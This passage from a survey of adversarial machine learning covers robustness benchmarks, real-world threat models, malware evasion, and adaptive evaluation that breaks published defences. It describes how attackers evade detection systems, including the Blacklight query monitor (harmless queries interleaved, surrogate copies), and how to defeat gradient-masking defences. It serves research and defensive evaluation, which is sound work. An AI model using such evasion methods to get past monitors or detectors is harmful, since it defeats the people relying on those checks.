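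$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

The numerator adds up the model's accuracy at six attack sizes. ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieves at each size, so a score of 50 means the model does half as well as models trained against that attack. The final score is the average over the six attacks.

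| Training on ImageNet-100 | Score against L∞ | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, best limit | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Beyond a certain point, training harder against L∞ raises the L∞ score but lowers the average for the other attacks, and testing only against L∞ would not reveal that drop. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of adversarial examples, raised a ResNet-50's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its accuracy on unaltered images.

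The score assumes that six attacks can represent the ones nobody has thought of, and that developers won't train on the six once they are public, which Kang and colleagues ask them not to do. An average can also hide a complete failure. A model that scores 100 against five attacks and 0 against the sixth averages about 83, but an attacker needs only the sixth. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

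The score also has the labelling problem. By definition, an unforeseen attack must not change the label that a person or some other perfect judge would give, and Kang and colleagues capped the attack sizes partly by whether the images confused people. A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* moves the benchmark to the full ImageNet and uses nineteen attacks, which are a broader sample of the possible attacks but still only a sample.

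*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formalizes the problem. The developer trains against a set of attacks $S$, but the real attacker has a larger set $T$ that contains all of $S$. Robust accuracy against $T$ cannot be higher than against $S$, so a good result on $S$ gives the developer only an upper limit on robust accuracy against the real attacker.

### Learning when nobody can write down the set

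Most training methods have the perturbation set built in. PGD's projection step, for example, works only if the developer can specify the set's boundary. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser and colleagues (2021) ask whether a developer can train a robust model without specifying the set. One of their motivating examples is the set of images that people can't tell apart from the original.

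The developer still needs some access to the set, and gets it through an attack oracle. This procedure takes a model and a labelled example, and either returns an allowed change that makes the model err or reports that none exists. The developer can combine it with an online learner, an algorithm that updates its model after every mistake. Suppose that some model of the chosen type is right on every allowed input, and that the learner never makes more than 50 mistakes on such a problem. The developer runs the oracle on each training example and updates the model after every successful attack. After at most 50 successful attacks, the oracle can find no more on the training examples, even though the developer has never seen a definition of the set.

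The rest of the theory is about how many training examples the developer needs for this robustness to carry over to new inputs, and how many times the developer has to call the oracle. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis with the same results, covers both.

The limit on mistakes is a strong assumption. It fails even for a rule as simple as "answer yes if this number is above a cut-off" when the number can take any value, because an opponent can keep choosing numbers in the range where the cut-off might still lie. The oracle must also never miss an attack, and PGD cannot guarantee this on a deep network. For the set of images that look the same to people, the oracle would have to identify those images, so it would have to supply the human judgement that the training method no longer needs.

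## What do attackers of real systems want and what can they do?

Attackers of real systems usually want a practical result, such as a paid invoice or an unlocked phone, and will use any input that works. They tend to have more freedom in choosing the input, and less knowledge of the model, than the attacker in most robustness research. Few have a reason to keep their changes to the input small.

### Five degrees of freedom

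Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack as a game whose rules a researcher must state. The rules cover the attacker's goal and knowledge, where the input comes from, what the attacker may do to it, and who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom the attacker may have over the input, and look for a real product or service to match each one.

| Degree of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
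|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Walking past guards and face-recognition cameras in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam that has to advertise something, or malware that has to work |
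| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Attackers sometimes have little need to hide their changes from people. Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to show that particular match, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed. Pirates use tricks such as cropping the picture, adding a wide border or filming a television screen, and viewers will put up with these as long as they can follow the fight.

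The voice assistant is a less clear-cut case. An attacker hides a command in an advertisement or a voicemail to make the device unlock a door or buy something. The recording needs to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room to hear it and the device doesn't announce what it is about to do. In an empty house, the input is unconstrained, and the attacker can play any noise that triggers the command. Similarly, if the guarded entrance had no guards, the person in disguise could wear anything that fools the camera.

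The attackers in the last three rows may not start from an original input. A thief holding up a mask to a phone, for example, isn't altering a photograph that the phone had classified correctly. A perturbation set is a set of changes to an original input, so it doesn't describe these attackers well.

### Who moves first

The defender has an easier task if the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train the next model to recognise them. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues built after noticing that spammers were misspelling telltale words. It couldn't stop every possible spam message, but it dealt with the misspellings spammers were using at the time.

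If the defender moves first and can't respond later, the model has to withstand every attack that anyone might invent. Research on small perturbations generally assumes this order, which is harder for the defender. Real contests tend to last many rounds, and the rules can favour either side. For example, a social network might ban someone after one forbidden upload, which leaves that person few chances to experiment.

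Gilmer and colleagues consider only attacks on a finished model through its inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader taxonomy of attacks in 2025. It separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, and sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disable a predictive system, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, which means getting the system to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. Attackers' capabilities include control over the training data, the model or its source code, and the ability to send queries. A small change to a test image is one of many attacks in the taxonomy. A developer can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but still has to work out which entries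 apply to a given product.

### Does any attacker need a small change?

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences set nearly the same rules for the attacker. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may add a change of limited size, measured by an Lp norm. They could not find a real system for which these rules described the threat.

In two of the examples used to motivate research on adversarial examples, the attacker has a simpler option. In the most common one, someone subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. They could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them over. In the other example, a driver alters a number plate so that only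 software misreads it. A person may review the traffic camera's photograph, so a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well would work better.

A subtle change can still help an attacker escape notice for longer or deny the attack more easily, as Gilmer and colleagues accept. But they argue that an attacker who fails to find an invisible change will try a visible one, so a defence that stops only invisible changes will not stop the attacker.

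"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also describes the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower standard accuracy. With the CIFAR-10 networks from the experiments on non-robust features, an attacker would need about 21 ordinary pictures on average to find an error in the standard network (95.25% accurate), but about 11 for the adversarially trained one (90.83%). People on Twitter were already fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs, in a similar way, with photographs of objects such as a traffic cone or a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

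Gilmer and colleagues tested how far protection against small changes extends by attacking an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background, by any amount, accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read every digit. Drawing a single random straight line across the image also caused mistakes, after a median of six attempts. The line attack required no access to the network's parameters or training data.

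Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with his co-authors' argument that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. In his view, the amount of space that errors occupy matters much less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each picture, a tiny part of the input space, yet that version fools most undefended models. A network with a few more ordinary errors may therefore be safer than one whose errors an attacker can produce on demand.

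The small-perturbation game was also meant to be more modest than many later papers suggest. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. So far the best methods have mostly trained directly against the chosen norm, and their protection has not carried over well. But the game has been useful as science, because the experiments with wrongly labelled images taught researchers something about what networks learn, whether or not anyone attacks real systems this way. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers give this kind of reason for their work when they have no concrete security threat in mind.

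### Malware that must still run

Malware authors can write any program they like, as long as it runs and does its damage. Most detectors classify a program using a list of numbers computed from it, for example with a 1 if the program requests access to the phone's contacts and a 0 if it doesn't. A gradient attack can easily find a list that evades the detector, but the attacker then needs a working program that produces that list.

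Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x$. In general nobody can run it backwards. They name four constraints that an attack on real objects has to respect:

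- The attacker has only certain transformations available, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The altered object has to keep its meaning. For malware, automated tests can check that the program still does the same thing.
- It has to look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It has to survive ordinary processing that involves no machine learning. If an attacker adds permissions that an app never uses, a simple tool can strip them out again.

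Meeting these constraints has side effects. Suppose a detector adds up weights for an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero. (The numbers here are invented.) A malicious app scores 0.8. The attacker finds a component, common in harmless apps, with a weight of −1.0, and expects a score of −0.2. But the component works only with certain parameters and supporting code, which bring in other features with a total weight of 0.3. The app now scores 0.1, so the detector still flags it. A second component might have side effects that help. In general the attacker can't predict them and has to search. Pierazzi and colleagues write the problem as

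$$\min_{\mathbf{T}} \; f_t\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big) = f_t(x + \delta + \eta)$$

where $\mathbf{T}$ is a sequence of transformations that meets all four constraints. The function $f_t$ is negative when the detector gives the label $t$ that the attacker wants, $\delta$ is the intended change to the features, and $\eta$ is the side effects.

They prove that if no allowed change to the features fools the detector, then no real program made from the original will fool it either. They also prove that a successful change to the features guarantees a successful program only if the attacker can produce every allowed combination of features. An attacker can roughly do this with images, by setting each pixel separately, but not with software.

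A test in feature space can therefore make a detector look weaker than it is, because it may count attacks that nobody could turn into a working program. If the test also lets the attacker change only a few features, it may leave out programs that a real attacker could easily write. Malware authors have no reason to keep to such a limit, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the size of the change matters less here.

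They then built an attack on DREBIN, a detector of Android malware that uses a weighted sum of this kind. Their program cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplants them into malicious ones. It only adds code, so the malicious part stays intact. On a collection of 170,000 apps, it evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly to force attackers to change more features. Each evasive app took a few minutes on average to produce. The attacker in these experiments knew everything about the detector, and the experiments didn't measure how often malware authors use such attacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) still calls adversarial attacks on malware detectors much harder than in other domains because of the gap between the two spaces.

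### What attackers have been caught doing

Evidence suggests that real attackers rarely use the methods in the research literature. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) worked with large companies on three case studies, one involving a deployed detector of phishing websites. Their material includes screenshots of 100 phishing pages they classed as evasive. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were small traces of adversarial inputs, but none came from a published attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

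Work on detectors that look for intruders in network traffic reaches similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues failed to identify a single real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that none should be expected in this setting, because outsiders can't see or query the model, and the measurements it uses depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change just one. Changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

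This evidence covers only the attacks that someone noticed, which may not include the most successful ones. An attacker can find adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. This search is slower than a gradient attack but can achieve the same result, so testing with gradients still gives a defender some idea of what a patient attacker could find without them.

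MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, includes several incidents in which someone did fool a working product:

- Researchers noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, was putting its spam model's scores in the headers of emails. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and designed messages against the copy that also got past the original.
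- The antivirus product Cylance contained a list of features of known harmless programs. Researchers extracted the list and added strings from it to malicious files, which the product then passed as harmless.
- In China, two fraudsters used photographs of other people and a deepfake app to pass a government face check. They fed the video directly into the check with a modified phone, and used the stolen identities to issue fake tax invoices.

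Only the third case was a crime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reports that it brought in $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues describe it as closer to brute force than to a designed attack. The other two cases show that a skilled person can attack a commercial model when the product reveals enough information.

### Defending the system around the model

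Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers expect the impossible of defences and too little of attacks. A defence must by itself protect a model against an attacker with full access and unlimited attempts, while an attack paper can assume that access without explaining how the attacker got it. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks at two leading security conferences in 2023, but only four on defences. All 31 evasion defences in the toolbox IBM maintains either modify the model or filter its inputs.

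One example from Eykholt and colleagues is an attack on a hospital's software for spotting staff who open patient records without good reason. A nurse or doctor hides an improper request by making extra requests for other records, chosen so that the software flags none of them. The published attack assumes that the attacker knows the model and all or part of the access records. One week of data contains about 82,500 requests, so even an attacker who needs just 30% of them must know about 24,700. But Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who works every day sees only about 140 patients a week. Someone in the IT department might have the access, but could probably also switch off the software or bypass it.

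A service can also defend itself without changing the model. Most attacks that work through queries send many nearly identical images, so the service can look for that pattern, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. In one test, a detector called Blacklight stored a kind of fingerprint of each of the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one matched. An attack called Square, which needs only the model's outputs, fooled an undefended copy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. When Blacklight was added, the attack succeeded undetected in 13 trials.

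An attacker can avoid detection by sending harmless images between attack queries. With 35 harmless rounds between attack rounds, the Square attack succeeded undetected in 23 trials, and with longer gaps almost every attack worked. But each attack then needed far more queries, and an attacker who guessed the length of the detector's memory wrongly would be detected. Eykholt and colleagues consider the delay useful because it gives the defender time to respond.

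The monitor worked even better against PGD, which succeeded unnoticed in only 7 trials, but that result means less because PGD needs the model's parameters, and an attacker who has those can run the attack on an unmonitored private copy. An attacker can also send varied, innocent-looking queries, train a copy on the answers and attack that copy unmonitored. Blacklight raised no false alarms on three collections of images and voice commands, though real users probably resubmit the same photograph more often than a test collection repeats one.

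Monitoring protects best when the attacker cannot get a copy of the model and every attempt leaves a record. Some systems also give outsiders almost no feedback. An attacker whose malware stops responding on a company's network may infer that a detector caught it, but learning the model's decision boundary this way is slow and laborious. Testing such a defence against an attacker who knows about it is called adaptive evaluation.

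### When is a robust model worth its price?

A company has to weigh the attacks that a robust model would stop against the extra mistakes it would make on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the standard model, $z$ the accuracy that the company would lose by choosing a robust one, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the standard model and that the robust model treats an attacked input like any other. The two models then cost the same when

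$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected cost of errors with the standard model, and the right side is the cost with the robust one. Solving for the accuracy loss gives

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is just $z = pA$. Raff and colleagues give the example of a standard model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of its inputs. A robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, less than one percentage point below the standard model's.

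The answer changes a good deal if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors. A bank may recover money from a customer who should not have received a loan, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the same formula gives a permitted loss of 8.7 points. If attacks also become ten times rarer, the permitted loss falls back to 0.9 points.

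It is generous to assume that the robust model resists every attack. The CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier are a more realistic example. Against L2 changes of up to 0.5, the standard network had no robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had 70.90%, though its standard accuracy was 4.42 points lower. If a successful attack does as much harm as an error on an ordinary input, the robust network is the better choice only when at least 5.9% of all inputs are attacks of that kind. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, about 0.6% is enough. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar estimate for adversarial logit pairing, another robust training method, which was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

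Training costs raise the bar further. If $D_R$ is the extra cost of the robust model, spread over the predictions it will make, and both kinds of error cost $c$, then the robust model pays only when

$$c\,(pA - z) > D_R$$

If $z$ is larger than $pA$, no amount of use will recover the cost. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That seems high for ordinary adversarial training, where ten steps of PGD multiply the computation for each pass through the data by roughly eleven, but larger networks and extra data can increase the total.

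$p$ is the hardest number to obtain. Raff and colleagues suggest that a company regularly check a random sample of its model's predictions by hand, which would at least show how common attacks could be. They acknowledge that their own estimates for different kinds of attack rest on judgement. They rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model or can only query it. They rate white-box evasion as impractical against a typical company, because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more simply edit the patient's record.

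Many risks have a cheaper remedy than a robust model. A company can ask users to register with a credit card, which makes repeated attempts riskier and more expensive. It can add hand-written rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. The Chinese tax office could have asked people to register in person and then given each of them a cryptographic key. A more robust face-recognition model might not have helped, since the fraudsters showed it realistic faces of real people.

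These remedies work less well when the attacker can get a copy of the model. Antivirus companies sell their products to the public, so anyone can buy one and study it for as long as they like. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable answers in the Cylance case. They also recommend planning for it at banks, at governments and their suppliers, and at companies whose models many other businesses build into their products. For everyone else, they expect an adversarial attack on the model to eventually become the easiest route left, as the company closes off the easier ones.

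## How is an evaluation fitted to a defence and its attacker?

An evaluator designs attacks against the particular defence and limits them to what the attacker could do. A fixed set of attacks is easier to run, but it measures resistance to those attacks and may reveal little about others.

Suppose a developer takes an undefended network and rounds its output scores to a very fine grid. The answers hardly change, but the scores are now flat almost everywhere. This is gradient masking, the problem that misled PGD on the L∞-trained MNIST network, and it makes the network seem about as accurate under attack as without one. The network is no safer, because an attacker can send in slightly different versions of an image, compare the scores and work out which way to change it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this example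 and proposes an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which states that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Many published defences turned out to work rather like the rounding trick, whether or not their developers intended it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a kind of gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence. The three researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's paper had set for the attacker.

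They found three causes, and a way round each:

- The defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Often this step cleans the image before classification, so that its output $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The attacker runs the whole defence to get its answer, but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step simply returned its input: $\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)$ at $z = g(x)$.
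- The defence makes random choices, so each gradient reflects only one draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- The defence runs a long computation on each image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back through it. The attacker searches only among images that this computation leaves unchanged, or uses the first trick again.

One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers built an attack for these codes and trained a network against it. The table shows their results and those for PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean images. All the results are on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of about 8/255.

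| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has none of these additions, kept 47% accuracy. Thermometer encoding therefore made adversarial training worse, because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack. In the original results, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack must have been missing many adversarial examples.

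Another of the nine defences randomly resizes each image and adds a border before classifying it. Its developers called an attack over a large number of these random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. For this reason, they object to arbitrary limits on an attacker's computation. Two models that fail equally often are equally robust, even if an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other.

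### Checks that expose a weak test

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was working properly. The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 start from the threat model, as explained earlier, and then list ways to find out whether an attack is working. Several rely on the fact that extra freedom can't make a competent attacker less successful:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one.
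- A larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and with no limit every attack should succeed.
- White-box attacks should do better than black-box attacks and random noise.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- The attack should work on the same model with the defence removed.

Some results are impossible whatever the defence. If an attacker may change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that limit. It used a group of networks whose outputs form an error-correcting code. Its developers had taken the steady fall in accuracy as the limit rose as proof that they weren't masking gradients, but their implementation took logarithms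 in a numerically unstable way, which corrupted the gradients. Removing those steps and making a few standard improvements to the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255 from the reported 57% to less than 5%.

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation and warn against following it mechanically. They put more weight on a change of attitude. Developers should work as hard to break a defence as they did to make it succeed, and others should try to break it too. They estimated that in 2019 there was only one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

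### Thirteen defences attacked again

Researchers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and defeated all of them. Many were no more robust than a model without the defence. The attacks used only known techniques, but no single technique would have defeated all thirteen.

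One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is an image classifier designed to have useless gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the prediction changes abruptly. Combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy was 50.0% on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

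The original test was misleading for two reasons. First, the developers ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them, although the defence was designed to defeat such attacks. Second, they needed an attack that did not use the gradient, and they chose to transfer adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A transfer test can therefore hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy, even if the true accuracy is zero. The developers did not try attacks that query the defended model itself.

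Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted how the network's scores changed along a random direction, over a distance of 0.1% of the pixel range. The scores stayed almost level, jumped, and then stayed almost level again. The slope at a single point therefore gave no hint of which direction to move in, but comparing points farther apart did. They used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope over a wider area around the image. An attack using this estimate reduced accuracy to 0.16% in 100 steps. A network of the same design with adversarial training but without the defence keeps more than 40% accuracy, so the defence had destroyed the protection it was meant to add to.

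Other tests had failed for more mundane reasons. A defence called Ensemble Diversity trains several networks together so that they disagree about the wrong answers. It had a reported accuracy of 48.4% under L∞ changes of up to 0.01, but the PGD attack behind that figure took only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. An attack with those settings can reach the edge of the allowed set from the original image only if every step goes in the same direction. The gradients were fine, and the attack simply needed more effort:

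| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

In a third case, the original test seemed so sound that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to hold. The defence uses an ordinary classifier to choose a label, then a detector trained adversarially for that label to accept or reject the image. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong-label detectors. But that detector might not match the label the classifier had chosen, and raising its score then achieved nothing. The new attack picked one wrong label at the start, targeted both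 the classifier and the matching detector, and tried each of the nine wrong labels in turn. This cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only about another point, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that the remaining robustness is real.

A mathematical proof can cover every attack within the stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. But Carlini and colleagues point out that it normally applies only to the inputs someone has checked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the guarantees from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice. It also reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive evaluation, but concludes that no current defence is satisfactory in scale, guarantees and practical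 robustness together.

### What a standard set of attacks adds

If every developer designs their own test, the developer with the weakest test may report the best result. Cascade adversarial training, a 2018 defence, had a reported accuracy of only 16% at an L∞ limit of 0.015, because its developers had used a strong attack. That result looked far worse than those reported for several defences whose accuracy later fell to zero, but Athalye and colleagues could not lower the 16% figure substantially.

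Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that developers could run a reasonably strong test without having to tune it. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when it has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
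- The same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for a misclassified image as close as possible to the original.
- Square, the black-box attack from the Blacklight test, with up to 5,000 queries.

The second attack needs a different loss because the usual one, cross-entropy, can hide the gradient. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 10, 8 and 5, and the first label is correct. Cross-entropy turns these scores into a probability of about 88% for the correct label, and the gradient is usable. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability now differs from 1 by only about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD stops working. The basic form of Croce and Hein's loss avoids this by using a ratio:

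$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$ before the multiplication and still −0.4 after it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but it can still overestimate robustness. Of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated, four were also in Croce and Hein's study, and AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with their own attacks. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, because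 its attacks are designed only to change the label.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its common test, so it accepts only some defences. Croce and colleagues exclude models that make random choices when classifying, models whose gradients are mostly zero, and models that run an optimization loop on each input. These exclusions closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. The standard attacks might rarely succeed against such a model only because they are poorly suited to it, and its rank would then overstate its robustness. Developers of an excluded defence have to show that it is robust using attacks of their own, but exclusion doesn't show that the defence is weak.

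Within those limits, the leaderboard makes models much easier to compare. Every model on a given list faces the same attacks with the same budget, so a gap between two scores probably reflects the models more than the effort put into testing them. The year-by-year progress described earlier would be hard to measure otherwise. The leaderboard also leaves room for adaptive attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best-known figure, which a stronger attack may have lowered. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still called RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind.

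### The best attack depends on the target

Could a larger collection of attacks remove the need for judgement? Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took eight well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces. An attack in their scheme needs a loss (four options), a rule for ranking the input values (three), a norm (three) and an optimizer (four). It may or may not start from a random point, and it may or may not use a particular change of variables to keep pixel values in range. That makes

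$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$$

attacks, of which 568 were new.

They ran these attacks on seven datasets, against models with and without adversarial training, and under threat models based on L0, L2 and L∞ that also counted the amount of computation used. For each setting, they found the lowest model accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, and ranked every attack by how close it came to that accuracy. The ranking depended heavily on the kind of data, whether the model had adversarial training, and the threat model. Even how much a single component helped an attack varied with the setting and the other components.

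*AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and reports that only very few outperform all the rest. This seems to conflict with what Sheatsley and colleagues found, but both findings can be true, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of photographs and Sheatsley and colleagues looked at a wider range of data. A short list of strong attacks may be a good starting point for photographs, but an attack's record on photographs is a weak reason to trust it on network traffic or malware. AttackBench also found faults that kept many implementations from finding better solutions or from running at all, so an evaluator can choose a good attack and still get a misleading result because the code is faulty.

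### A worked example

The evaluator writes down a threat model before choosing any attacks. The example below uses invented entries for the filter introduced earlier, which has to block pirated streams of a pay-per-view boxing match. It also includes a typical CIFAR-10 test of the kind RobustBench uses, for comparison.

| | CIFAR-10 test | Filter for pirated streams |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Show the whole match without being blocked |
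| Allowed edits | Change each colour value by up to 8/255 | Crop, mirror, recolour, add a border or film a screen |
| Knowledge | Everything, including the parameters | How the filter works, but not its parameters or its reference recordings |
| Queries | As many as the attacks use | 20 trial streams before the match |
| Success test | The model gives a wrong label | The stream runs to the end, and nine out of ten viewers say they could follow the fight |

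Next, the evaluator fits the attacks to the defence. Suppose the filter crops any border, compares the remaining picture with the official broadcast every ten seconds, and blocks the stream after three matches in a row. An attack that only distorts the picture doesn't target the cropping or the three-match rule. A better attack might use a patterned border that makes the filter crop too much of the picture. Another might change the edit every twenty seconds, so the filter rarely finds three matches in a row. Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defences often fail at one or two components, and that attacks aimed at those components tend to be simpler and stronger.

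The earlier checks carry over with small changes. Heavier cropping should get more streams past the filter. A completely different programme should get through every time, and if it doesn't, the filter or the test is faulty. The evaluator also has to count how many legitimate streams the filter blocks, since a filter could stop every pirate by blocking everything.

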